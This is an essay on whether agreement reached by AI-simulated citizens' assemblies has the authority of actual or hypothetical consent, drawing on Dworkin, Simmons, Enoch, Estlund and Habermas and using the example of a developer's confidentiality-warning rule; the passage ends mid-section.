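# Whether a modeled agreement carries the authority of an actual agreement

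## Actual, hypothetical and modeled agreement

A modeled agreement is the result of a discussion in which an AI system, usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, plays the parts of real people. A researcher or a company describes the people to the system, gives it a question, has it write out a discussion and a vote, and presents the outcome as what the real people would agree to. Part of the appeal is speed, because a language model can write out a discussion in minutes. A government that wants a considered public view can instead convene a citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lottery study a question together and recommend an answer, but that takes weeks or months.

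Experiments can test whether the outcome is accurate, and recent results are poor. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested whether simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do, and all five leading models failed. Better models might pass, but it would still be an open moral question whether the people they imitate would be bound by the outcome, as they might be if they had met and agreed to it themselves. The question has a long history, because political philosophers were arguing about hypothetical agreements centuries before anyone could simulate one.

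An *actual agreement* is one that the people concerned have made themselves, through words or actions. Two neighbours make one when they shake hands on the cost of a fence. A passenger makes one by getting into a taxi and giving an address, and owes the fare even without mentioning payment.

A *hypothetical agreement* is one that people would make under stated conditions but have not made. It is a standard tool of social-contract theory, which *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) loosely describes as an approach to justification that rests on the idea of rational agreement. Some contract theories ask what people have consented to. Others ask what they would consent to if they were, say, free, equal and reasonable, and nobody has to hold a vote to apply that test. (Ronald Dworkin's famous objection is that a hypothetical contract binds no one.)

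A modeled agreement has features of both actual and hypothetical agreement. Each *modeled participant* is an AI-generated stand-in for an actual person, its *real counterpart*. The agreement happens on a particular day and leaves a transcript in which someone can count the votes, but the real counterparts may have been unaware of it at the time.

| | Who performs the act of agreeing | Did it take place? | Whom it concerns |
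|---|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement | The people concerned | Yes | Those same people |
| Hypothetical agreement | Nobody | No | The people who would agree |
| Modeled agreement | None of the people concerned; a language model generates the words | The computation did; the people's own agreement did not | The real counterparts, and anyone else who comes under the rule |

The transcript of a modeled agreement matters to the real people it represents only because someone claims it shows what they would agree to. That claim may be wrong, and even if it is right, a hypothetical agreement may lack the force of an actual one.

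Some software helps real people agree instead of modeling their agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists language models that summarize what participants have written or combine their opinions to increase collective support, and the Habermas Machine drafts group statements for real participants to criticize and rank. If those people accept a statement at the end, their agreement is actual, regardless of who or what wrote the draft.

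### What an act of consent changes

Taking a bicycle from someone's garden is theft, but if the owner has agreed to lend it, the same act is borrowing. Philosophers call the ability to change rights and duties by an act intended to change them a *normative power*. The owner uses this power in agreeing to the loan, as does someone who makes a promise. Breaking a neighbour's window also creates a duty to pay for the damage, but it doesn't involve a normative power, because the duty arises whether or not the person intended to take it on.

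An agreement's authority depends partly on who makes it. Even if the owner's brother knows for certain that she would have lent the bicycle, he cannot lend it for her unless she has put him in charge of it.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, an article about the right of states to rule, the political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) writes that unwise consent can still bind, but consent does not bind if the person was unfree or uninformed, or if the arrangement is immoral. He also separates consent from approval. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, count a government as legitimate when its subjects believe in it or feel loyal to it. Simmons objects that a government could then create its own right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects. If he is right, a model that correctly predicts that someone would approve of a rule has not thereby predicted that they would consent to it.

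### Authority, legitimacy and evidence

Simmons mainly wants to distinguish two ways of judging a state. To *justify* an institution is to show that it is morally acceptable, a good bargain, or both, which in practice mostly means answering objections to it. He argues that whether the institution has rights over a particular person is a separate question. He compares the institution to a business, which can be efficient, generous and exemplary in its dealings with willing clients without gaining a right to have you as a client.

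States claim a right that the firm lacks, which Simmons calls legitimacy. It is an exclusive right to impose binding duties on subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce those who do not. Parts of this right can exist without the others. In a boxing match, for example, each boxer is permitted to hit the other, but neither has a duty to stand still for it. Some theorists whom Simmons cites use "legitimacy" for roughly this kind of permission, on which a state may do no wrong in using force although nobody has a duty to obey. Here, *authority* means the standing to create duties for others by deciding. *Legitimacy*, in the narrower use, means the right to impose a decision on people, which is different from the decision being good.

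An agreement may also supply evidence that a rule is justified. Suppose twelve people who began at odds have heard the objections to a rule and all end up accepting it. The objections, or at least the obvious ones, probably have answers. An outsider can use that evidence as well as any of the twelve can, but does not inherit their consent, because they committed only themselves. Simmons makes a related point about John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose view he defends: an argument that limited government is good may give people a reason to consent to one, but it does not show that they have consented, or that anybody may assume they have.

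Evidence is therefore the easiest of the three for a modeled agreement to supply, if the model is accurate. A defender needs a further argument for authority and legitimacy, and one tradition offers it. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when its use accords with a constitution whose essentials reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse. They don't have to have actually agreed to it. Simmons traces the approach to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people can enjoy their rights only under a common system of law, and that everyone therefore has a duty to enter one. If endorsement by reasonable citizens is enough, then a good method of finding out what they would endorse seems to be a way to establish legitimacy.

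This helps the defender less than it seems to. Simmons thinks that Rawls probably has only the permission in mind, given Rawls's doubts about whether citizens have a general duty to obey. Kant's argument depends on the moral necessity of living under some state, and it is not obvious that everyone has a duty to live under a company's rule for its chatbot. Rawls's test also concerns reasonable citizens, whereas a language model with a realistic profile is supposed to predict what a particular person would say, reasonable or not. A developer could instruct the model to make everybody reasonable, but that would make them less like their real counterparts.

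Simmons objects that theories of hypothetical choice draw on the appeal of real choice while largely disregarding it. He compares appeals to what anyone ought to choose, to what I ought to choose given my own interests and values, and to what I have in fact chosen. The second is more personal than the first, but a person may still experience it as an outside and possibly paternalistic constraint. Only the third makes the constraint a product of how the person has lived. He calls judgments of an institution's general qualities *generic* and judgments of its history with a particular individual *transactional*. A modeled agreement can represent an individual's values in great detail without involving any transaction with her.

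### How a modeled discussion runs

Recent experiments differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps.

1. **Sample profiles.** The designers decide who is to be in the room. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses the records of real respondents to the survey that preceded a 2017 poll in South Korea on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. This was a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they hear balanced information and discuss it. In a pilot for *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), the researchers sorted the answers that members of citizens' assemblies had given before deliberating into five clusters per topic. One language model wrote up each cluster as a description of values, and a second model checked the description by trying to recover from it the considerations that defined the cluster.

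2. **Condition the model.** The profile goes into the model's instructions, so that the text it generates fits that person. Designers can instead train the model further on records of how such people talk. One model can play every part.

3. **Run rounds of discussion.** Each modeled participant's statement goes into the text to which the next ones respond. The basic prompt in *The Deliberative Deficit* simply announces a citizens' assembly on a topic and asks for deliberation. A longer version asks for respect, reasons, an eye to the common good and "a shared understanding of the topic". Facilitators ask real assemblies for much the same. Still, if the instructions push towards agreement, the fact that agreement follows is weaker evidence about the people.

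4. **Poll the participants.** Asking the same questions before and after the discussion shows whether it moved anybody.

5. **Report the result.** Someone chooses how to turn the answers into one answer, by majority, by compromise or by some other rule, and publishes it.

The first step also determines whether a profile corresponds to a particular person. If it comes from one respondent's record, that respondent could in principle be found and asked. A profile of a cluster represents a type of person, so no individual could object that it misrepresented her in particular.

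### Two proposals

In March 2023, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published an early plan in a personal capacity, *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023). It addresses a problem of scale, since a chatbot faces millions of small questions about values, such as how to respond when a user asks about abortion, and one reasonably representative assembly of real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leike proposed collecting such questions and paying people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on some of them with the help of AI assistants. Each participant would also write a page or two on the experiences that shaped their views. Developers would train a language model to imitate the recorded discussions, given these personal accounts, and then run it on new questions.

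He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to contest it. Pressing it would start a simulated assembly on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the whole discussion or join in. If the assembly disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

Leike claimed fairly little for the result. He wanted a much cheaper approximation to human decisions, with real people still involved in every important decision and developers continuing to check the simulations against real deliberators. He considered it a big drawback for legitimacy that people do not actually take part. He also noted that when a decision goes wrong there is nobody to blame, because no person made it. As he pointed out, most people do not take part in a real assembly either, but anyone could have been selected for one.

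Two years later a team from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities put a much thinner simulation to use. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had found that language models hold fairly consistent preferences between states of the world, some of them objectionable, and wanted to replace those preferences with better ones. Their target was the preferences of a "citizen assembly". For each question they drew six profiles from US census data, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state of residence, and assigned each a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then cast one vote per profile for outcome A or outcome B. The share of votes for A became the target:

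p(A preferred to B) = votes for A ÷ 6

The target could take only seven values. The simulation included no discussion, so it produced a tally of modeled votes rather than an agreement that anyone reached. The model also had instructions not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. Someone chose those instructions, and they could easily shift the votes on a political question.

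The team trained a smaller model on 10,196 such questions and tested it on 2,550 others. Its match rate with the assembly's majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. That is a good result for the training method, but both percentages compare one model's answers with another's, so they don't measure how closely the simulated votes match those of real Americans.

### The 500 citizens and Mina

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its assistant may break a user's confidence to warn someone in danger, for instance when a user describes a plan to hurt a former partner. The developer conditions a model on 500 profiles from an old public survey and runs several rounds of discussion among the modeled participants. It then polls them on a rule allowing such warnings, and 410 (82%) accept it. The developer adopts the rule and announces that citizens, after deliberation, support it.

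Mina is one of the 500 real counterparts. She answered the survey years ago and uses the assistant now. Nobody asked her about the rule, and she objects when she hears of it because she does not trust software to judge what counts as danger. Letting her switch the rule off for her own conversations would not settle the matter, since the person the assistant might warn also has a stake in it.

Mina's modeled participant may have been among the 410 or the other 90, but either way Mina herself has done nothing that could waive her claim to confidence. A real assembly might not have got her agreement either. With the same count, 90 real people would have voted against the rule, and Mina might have been one of them. Any case for holding her to the result would then have had to rest on her part in the procedure, where she could have argued against the rule and voted on it.

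The developer might make any of three claims to Mina. The weakest is that 82% support after discussion is some evidence that the rule is a good one. Mina can accept that and still object, or she can question the model. A stronger claim is that the developer may apply the rule to her conversations without wronging her. The strongest is that the result gives her a duty, so that obstructing a warning would be wrong. Grave danger to a third person might support either of the stronger claims without a vote, in which case the 410 acceptances add nothing. If the danger is not enough by itself, the developer has to explain how a model's output could supply the rest of the justification.

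## The objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one

The developer's most natural answer to Mina is that people like her would have agreed to the rule if someone had asked them. Rawls gave the best-known argument of this kind. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own tastes, talents, ambitions or convictions, a situation he called the *original position*. He argued that they would choose, roughly, the largest political liberty that everyone can share equally, and no inequality of wealth or power unless it benefits the worst-off. Many critics doubted that they would choose these principles. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, was willing to suppose that they would, but asked why their choice should matter to people who had not made it.

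### The card game and the painting

Dworkin writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract. A real contract, he points out, adds something to the reasons people had for signing it. If a group has agreed in advance how to settle its disputes, that agreement is itself a strong argument for settling them that way, even against a member who misjudged her own interest when she signed. The claim that she would have signed provides no comparable argument.

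Players cannot enforce a ground rule against another player merely because he would have accepted it if they had asked him before the game. His reasons for accepting it may also make it fair to enforce, but then the others should cite those reasons.

Dworkin makes the point again with a poker game. Halfway through a hand, the players find that the deck is one card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but another refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player protests that the second would certainly have agreed to this beforehand. Even if he would have, the real argument is that throwing the hand in is obviously fair, and if the second player can answer that argument, the claim that he would have agreed gives him nothing more to answer. Sometimes a hypothetical agreement does not even point to a good argument. The second player might have agreed only because he badly wanted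 to play and would have given in to anyone who insisted. He can then admit that he would have agreed and say he was lucky that nobody raised the matter.

Modeled discussions could easily produce agreement without persuasion. A modeled participant may go along with the rest because the profile describes an accommodating person, or because the language model tends to write agreeable text. A count of 410 acceptances doesn't distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who gave in.

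It also matters when the person would have agreed. Dworkin imagines a man who owns a painting, doesn't know its value on Monday, and would sell it that day for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Dworkin thinks it would plainly be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted on Monday. Mina's profile comes from a survey she answered years ago, and she might well have accepted the rule then. If she has since learned enough about such software to distrust it, her earlier willingness is like the owner's on Monday.

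Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Suppose a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, and gives him one. If the man later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion, the doctor can fairly reply that he would have consented, because at the time and in those circumstances he was already inclined to accept. The patient lost nothing by not being asked. The developer cannot use this excuse while Mina is awake and reachable, because not asking her takes away her chance to say no.

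A defender might appeal to interests instead of agreement, arguing that what people would choose shows what is good for them. Dworkin replies that choices made in ignorance can reveal only people's *antecedent* interests, which may differ from their *actual* interests. At a racetrack, backing the horse with the best odds is in a bettor's antecedent interest even if the horse loses, but her actual interest lies in backing the winner, however silly that bet looked when she made it. Someone with a ticket on a longshot might sensibly have sold it before the race for twice what she paid, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. Similarly, a warning rule could be a good bet for users in general before any of them has confided anything, but a bad one for a user whom the assistant has misunderstood.

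Dworkin concedes that the original position may call attention to some independent argument for Rawls's principles, and he goes on to look for one. He has no general objection to such devices. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin's own theory of equality uses a hypothetical insurance scheme to work out how to compensate people for misfortunes such as disability and ill health. A modeled agreement could be useful in the same way. If the transcript contains a good argument for warning people in danger, the developer can put that argument to Mina, though it would be just as good if one employee had thought of it alone.

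### An unused power and the reasons behind it

These examples support two objections, which David Enoch (2017) states separately in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. The simpler one is that a normative power, such as an owner's power to lend her bicycle, has its usual effect only if its holder exercises it. On this view, hypothetical consent is useless, because it makes no difference that the owner would have exercised her power in other circumstances.

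The other objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. Take an unconscious patient who would accept a transfusion if she were awake. She would accept it because she wants to go on living, fears death, and cares about her family and her projects. Those look like good enough reasons to treat her, whatever she would have said. Enoch turns this thought into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. The *Normative Upshot* is whatever the hypothetical consent is supposed to establish, such as the doctor's permission to give the transfusion. The *Underlying Reasons* are whatever makes it true that the person would consent. The argument then runs:

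1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

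A defender could deny premise 2 and claim that nothing underlies the hypothetical consent. Enoch finds this implausible, because theorists pick one hypothetical situation out of infinitely many, presumably because people in it respond better to the considerations that matter. Denying premise 3 seems to him hard to justify without explaining why the "in virtue of" relation isn't transitive. He takes more seriously the worry that "in virtue of" changes its meaning between premises. If the patient would have consented for bad reasons, those reasons would explain her consent without justifying anything. But a defender can't use this reply when the theorist asks what someone would accept if he were rational, because a rational person's reasons are supposed to be good.

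Enoch accepts the argument up to step 4 but rejects step 5. He compares it to a parallel argument in science. Biological facts depend on chemical facts, and chemical facts depend on physical ones, yet chemistry still explains much of biology. Suppose that any of three physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and that some biological process requires only that the substance be soluble. The best explanation of the process includes the solubility but not which structure produced it. Philosophers call a property like solubility *multiply realizable* because different underlying facts can give rise to it.

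Consent may also be multiply realizable. The patient might have accepted the transfusion because she feared death, because she obeys doctors, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in roughly all and only the cases in which she would have consented, for whatever reason, then her consent matters regardless of the particular reason behind it. People treat actual consent in much the same way, since a borrower with the owner's permission does not usually need to know why she gave it.

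This reply makes a defence of hypothetical consent possible but does not supply one. Whether such a defence works depends largely on the condition under which the person would consent. Enoch thinks that conditions like "if she were conscious" may well pass the test. So may "if he knew": a bystander who holds a stranger back from an unstable bridge cares only that the stranger would turn round if he knew about the danger, not why he would. "If he were rational" seems to fail, because asking what a rational citizen would accept is already asking what there is good reason to accept, which makes the consent redundant again. Enoch allows that this condition might still pass if being rational means only choosing effective means to one's own ends, or if all that matters is that the citizen has reasons of some kind for consenting.

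The condition in a modeled discussion is something like "if they had talked it over properly", and what that means depends on the purpose of the discussion. When the discussion is meant to give people facts they lack, the case resembles the bridge example. But a developer may also instruct the modeled participants to weigh reasons fairly and look to the common good, because people who do so reach better answers. That condition is close to "if they were rational", and the developer might as well skip the participants and present the reasons.

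### Will or reason

Enoch, following Waldron's *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism* (1987), distinguishes two kinds of consent theory. A will-based theorist appeals to consent to show that a person has engaged her will in the right way, while a reason-based theorist appeals to it to show that she has the right kind of reasons. Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* quotes Waldron's remark that in moving from what people accept to what they would accept, "we shift our emphasis away from the will".

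The two objections can therefore leave a defender of hypothetical consent with a dilemma. If hypothetical consent matters because of the will, the defender has to explain how something a person did not do can engage her will. If it matters because of reasons, the Transitivity Argument may make it redundant. To answer both objections, the defender has to find something that belongs to this particular person's will but does not depend on her having exercised it. Enoch thinks deep commitments, such as a patient's religion, sometimes qualify. He does not think they can give a state authority, because political authority is largely about who has the last say, and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of it "hopeless".

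Anyone who writes the instructions for a modeled discussion has to choose how realistic to make the participants, since making them more reasonable makes them less like their real counterparts. Realistic participants, with grudges and blind spots, may show what people are inclined to accept, but they are a poor guide to what people have good reason to accept. Even a perfect model of Mina would show only how she is disposed to choose, and she would still not have made the choice.

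### Justification without obligation

Stark agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent creates no obligations. If someone weeds a garden uninvited and then demands $25 because the owner would have agreed to pay it, he has no right to the money. He would have had a right to it if she had promised to pay.

Stark denies that this objection is a problem for every theory that uses hypothetical consent. Hardly anyone thinks that the duty not to harm people needlessly depends on having agreed to it, so a moral philosopher can ask which principles people would agree to without claiming that anyone has agreed to them. For political theories, Stark makes a distinction similar to Simmons's. Hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, but a theorist needs a further argument to show that citizens must obey it or that the state may force them to. Rawls offered one when he argued for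 a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions.

Stark argues that, for theorists like Rawls, principles are just because suitably idealized people would choose them. A critic in Dworkin's camp would say that such people would choose the principles because they are just, which makes the choice a mere illustration. Stark reasons that members of a modern society hold very different moral and religious views, so a justification addressed to all of them cannot rest on any one of those views. They can instead share the test of what people would choose if they were rational, understood human needs and, in some versions, did not know the facts about themselves that would bias them. She argues that any actual person has reason to adopt what such people would choose.

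This argument does not carry over to realistic modeled participants, because all of its justification comes from the idealization. If 410 modeled survey respondents accept the warning rule, it does not follow that every actual person has reason to accept it. The developer could model idealized choosers instead, but they would not need to resemble Mina or the other 499 respondents, so there would be little point in starting from the survey. Even if this succeeded, it would show only that people have reason to accept the rule, which is part of what the developer wants. Stark notes that an operation a patient has good reason to undergo is still not voluntary if it takes place against her will.

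### Consent that a person ought to give

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) argues that a person can have a real duty to obey an authority she never consented to. On the usual view, some consent is null, and most people would count consent to become a slave as an example, even if the person truly wanted it. Yet consent theorists let any refusal block authority, however bad the refusal is. Estlund asks why a morally wrong refusal cannot also be null. On his view, which he calls *normative consent*, a person can come under authority because it would have been wrong for her to refuse it. Her moral situation is then the same as if she had consented.

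Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. Most readers will agree that he is wrong to refuse. If refusing frees him from her authority, he escapes it only because he is despicable, which Estlund finds hard to believe. Estlund adds that her authority is real because Joe's duty survives her minor mistakes. If she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks it would be wiser to secure fresh water first, he should normally still get the bandages.

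Estlund's view should interest anyone who models agreement, because it does not require that anyone be asked to consent. He argues that if a person would come under the authority whether she consented or refused, it hardly matters that she never had the chance to do either.

Some wrongful refusals keep their force. A man who has recently borrowed his friend's car several times may be wrong to refuse to lend her his own, but she still may not take it. A refusal of sex makes sex impermissible even if the refusal wrongs a partner. By contrast, a roommate who never lets anyone play the stereo eventually loses her say. Estlund admits he has no criterion for telling these cases apart. He notes one possible difference, which is that overriding the refusal of sex or of the car would permit interference with someone's body or property, whereas the flight attendant's authority only puts Joe under a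 duty and does not in itself permit anyone to do anything.

That difference would matter to Mina. An assistant that warns a third person discloses what she said in confidence, which seems closer to taking the car than to playing the stereo. Even if the developer could show that she would be wrong to refuse the rule, that might give her a duty not to obstruct warnings without giving the developer permission to issue them.

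The Transitivity Argument also threatens normative consent. Joe would be wrong to refuse because people are hurt and the attendant knows how to organize help, and those facts seem enough to give him a duty to follow her orders without any appeal to consent. Enoch cites Gopal Sreenivasan's 2009 commentary on Estlund, "Oh, But You Should Have", among other works, for this criticism. Enoch considers normative consent especially vulnerable because its hypothetical condition is a moral one. Asking what Joe *should* consent to means asking about moral reasons from the start.

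Estlund had already considered an objection of this kind. He answers that a person can have a duty to accept a new authority when no authority yet exists. Suppose a driver asks a passenger to follow the driver's reasonable instructions about looking after the car. Refusing might be wrong only because it would be very rude, and that rudeness is not itself a reason to obey orders. So Estlund holds that the background facts are sufficient to create a duty to consent, and that this duty is sufficient to create authority, but that the facts alone are not sufficient to create authority. In effect he rejects premise 3.

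The car example makes that more plausible than it first sounds. It helps less with the crash, where Joe appears to have enough reason to obey even if consent never comes up. Edmundson (2011) is also unpersuaded. He argues in *Consent & Its Cousins* that consent theories cannot claim enough of consent's virtues to vindicate political obligation.

Even if Estlund is right, predicting people's answers would not help the developer. An accurate model would predict Joe's actual refusal to help, but that refusal would be null. On this theory, the warning rule's authority depends on whether Mina would be *wrong* to refuse it. If she would be, the rule would have the same authority with 410 acceptances as with none.

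### What running the model adds

A defender could object that all this concerns agreements that never happened. Dworkin's poker players never discussed short decks, whereas the developer has a transcript and a count.

Mina and the other real counterparts took no part in the modeled agreement. A theatre company might study the residents of a street, improvise a residents' meeting on stage and end the play with the characters signing a contract to pay for a new road. The performance and the signatures would be real, but neither the residents nor the actors, who signed in character, would owe anything for the road. Better research and acting would make the play a more reliable guide to what the residents would do, but the residents still wouldn't owe any money.

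A single run of the model lacks the special status of a real vote. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run with the same 500 profiles might produce 230 acceptances instead of 410. The developer would have to treat each run as a sample, and the sensible response would be to average many runs. A real vote counts because citizens cast it on that occasion. If they pass a rule by a narrow margin, the losing side cannot overturn it by proving that the same citizens would have voted the other way a week later.

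Still, some procedures have results that count because someone carried them out. Rawls called one kind *pure procedural justice*, in which no independent standard picks out the right result and any result of a fair procedure is fair. Stark notes that, for Rawls, the procedure must actually take place. In a lottery for a spare concert ticket, nobody has a special claim to the ticket before the draw, and the winner has one afterwards, even though another draw might have gone differently. Since a machine can make the draw, a language model might be able to settle a question in the same way. But a draw settles things only among people who have accepted it or have some other duty to go along with it, and it is fair because everyone has an equal chance, not because anyone has predicted what the entrants would decide. A developer that relied on this argument would first have to get Mina to accept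 the procedure, and if she did, a coin toss might settle the question as well as the model could.

A run can also change the developer's duties. Suppose the developer publicly promises beforehand to adopt whatever rule the modeled participants accept. Once the run produces the 410 acceptances, users can fairly complain if the developer does something else. They would have no such complaint if the acceptances were merely supposed. This duty comes from the promise, which the developer made for itself and could not make for Mina.

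## Why Habermas requires people to take part in the discussion

The developer could appeal to the discussion instead of consent. If people argue over a rule until nobody still objects, perhaps the discussion itself makes the rule binding. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, defended a view of this kind, called *discourse ethics*. His view seems to support the developer's case, but he thought the people affected must do the arguing themselves.

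Discourse ethics began as a revision of Kant. Kant's categorical imperative tells a person to act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that she could also will as a law for everyone. Habermas calls this test *monological* because one person can carry it out alone, by imagining how things are for everybody else. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, replaces it with a *dialogical* procedure of argument, in which a person has to put the proposed rule to the others and find out whether they accept it.

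### The two principles

Habermas set out two principles in his 1983 essay "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the wording of both.

- The *discourse principle*, (D): the only norms that can claim to be valid are those that "meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" affected, "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse".
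- The *universalization principle*, (U): a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of it "can be anticipated to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests", and prefers them to those of the known alternatives.

A norm is a general rule of conduct. A practical discourse is an argument about what to do, in which the speakers try to convince one another by reasons alone. Habermas borrows sample rules for such a discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them.

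The words "or could meet" seem to allow hypothetical agreement again. Later versions are no stricter, since by 1992 (D) mentioned only what everyone possibly affected "could agree" to. A developer with a good model might therefore claim to have shown that the warning rule could meet with approval, which is apparently all that (D) requires.

Even if that claim is right, the developer cannot conclude from it that a norm is valid, because the 1983 version of (D) makes the ability to win approval only a necessary condition of validity. Habermas later made (U) a sufficient condition as well, so that a norm is valid if all concerned could freely accept its effects. But he added that they must be able to accept those effects *jointly*, which separate predictions about each person do not establish.

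Both principles also require everyone's approval, and the developer's simulation left 90 modeled participants unpersuaded. Habermas has another principle for legislation, where fair compromises can count alongside moral reasons, but it applies to statutes made through a legally constituted process, and a company's rule for its chatbot isn't made that way. To strengthen the developer's case, suppose that another round of discussion persuades the 90. The 500 are still not everyone affected, because the assistant has other users and may send warnings to people who have never used it. But with no dissenters left, the remaining objection is that none of the real people took part.

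### The argument for a real discussion

The 1983 essay argues for *real discourse*, meaning an argument that the people affected actually carry out. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. A norm is justified only if it gives equal consideration to the interests of each person affected.
2. When other people state a person's interests for her, they tend to distort them by seeing them from their own position. Her best protection is to take part.
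3. Her own account of her interests may also be mistaken. She describes her needs in terms that she shares with other people, so those people must be able to criticize the description.
4. If everyone thinks alone and then votes, they may all give the same answer without having convinced one another. Only an argument that they conduct together lets them know that they have.
5. So justifying a norm requires real discourse.

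Mina's case illustrates premise 2. A model that has only her old survey answers might make her modeled participant say that she values her privacy. That sounds plausible, but her concern is that software would decide what counts as danger. Even a long discussion of privacy could fail to address that concern.

Kant thought that a person could test a norm by imagining herself in everyone else's place. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, replies that Kant underestimated how far history and tradition shape people's understanding of themselves. Kant's method may work when people lead similar lives and want similar things. In a society with many religions and outlooks, each person also has to test the norm from her own understanding of herself and the world.

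Premise 3 stops this from making each person infallible about herself. Imagine that Mina does take part and says that she does not trust software to recognize danger. A man whose sister was attacked asks whether she would accept the rule if a trained person read each conversation before anyone sent a warning. In trying to answer him, she realizes that she would mind a human reader just as much, because she wants one place where nobody is assessing her. Habermas says that participants must be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves in this way, including the language they use for them. (Whether Mina had this view before the man asked is a further question.)

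Premise 4 is less obvious. Suppose ten neighbours each decide, on their own, that dogs in the shared garden should be on a lead. One is afraid of dogs, another is protecting her tulips, and a third thinks the law requires it. If one of the ten then lets his dog loose, the others cannot tell him that they all settled this together for reasons he accepted, because they never exchanged reasons and he may think theirs are silly.

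Bargaining would not be enough for the neighbours either. Habermas distinguishes a contract, which each party accepts out of self-interest, from agreement in a discourse, which people reach because the same reasons have convinced them. Dworkin's poker player, who would have accepted a rule just to get the game started, would not have agreed in this second sense.

### What a perfect model would leave out

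These premises support two readings of the participation requirement. On the *epistemic* reading, people must take part because nobody can imagine them well enough to know what they would accept. On the *constitutive* reading, their taking part is part of what makes the norm valid. Premises 2 and 3 mostly support the epistemic reading, since they are about getting people's interests right. Premise 4 somewhat favors the constitutive reading, because it concerns something the participants gain only by arguing with each other.

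Habermas gives the clearest support for the constitutive reading when he compares moral rightness with factual truth. When people agree on a factual claim after a proper discussion, their agreement is a sign that the claim is true. When they agree on a norm, he writes, the agreement "itself contributes to the fulfillment of its conditions of validity". For example, if the farmers below a dam debate how to share its water in a drought and agree on a rule, their agreement is part of what makes the rule valid among them, whereas geologists who agree that the dam stands on limestone do not help to make the rock limestone.

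Habermas also calls each person's yes or no "nonsubstitutable". In the earlier article, he writes that unless each person is free to give or refuse assent, consent is "merely factual rather than truly universal".

A perfect model would predict without error what every affected person would say in a real discourse, including the man's question and what Mina would discover about herself in trying to answer it. Even this model might have a limit that more computing power could not remove. In an essay reprinted in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics with Habermas, points out that people who learn of a prediction about themselves can react in ways that make it come true or prevent it. He thinks Marx's forecast that workers would become ever poorer failed because workers formed trade unions and governments introduced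 reforms in response to it. Mina might accept the rule after an open discussion but reject it on hearing that a company had already calculated that she would accept it. The developer could avoid this by keeping the calculation secret, but then it could not cite the result to her.

If the model could overcome that limit too, it would satisfy the epistemic reading. The developer would already know what the discussion would conclude, so holding it would add no information about what people would accept.

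Even a perfectly accurate model would not satisfy the constitutive reading. A pollster who never made a mistake could announce in March who would win an election in May, but the winner would have no right to take office in March. In the same way, the developer would know that Mina was going to say yes, but she would not yet have said it. She and the others would not have convinced one another of anything, and could at most read a prediction that they would have.

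The philosopher Christopher McMahon, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a difficulty for the constitutive reading. "Dialogical" might have a weak sense, in which people judge independently and their judgments happen to coincide, which a perfect model could establish. It might instead have a strong sense, in which only a judgment that everyone makes together counts. McMahon thinks Habermas needs the strong sense, and that it is incoherent. Each participant would have to suspend judgment until all the others had voted, so nobody would have a reason to judge for herself. And nobody could ever break a valid norm, because any deviation would end the consensus that made the norm valid.

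The charge about suspending judgment seems answerable. A committee member can be convinced that a motion is right and argue for it before the vote, while knowing that it has no force until the committee passes it. The charge about breaking norms confuses disobeying a norm with withdrawing one's agreement to it. Habermas discusses people who act against their better judgment and have a bad conscience about it, and these people still accept the norm they are breaking. A sincere change of mind is harder for him to explain. If Mina accepted the rule last year and now has a new objection that nobody can answer, he has to say either that the rule has lost its validity or that it never had it. He calls the participants' reasoning fallible, which suggests the second answer, but then last year's agreement contributed less to the rule's validity than it seemed to.

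### One system writing every part

A modeled discussion at least looks more like a dialogue than Kant's test does. The 500 modeled participants state objections and answer each other, and some change their minds.

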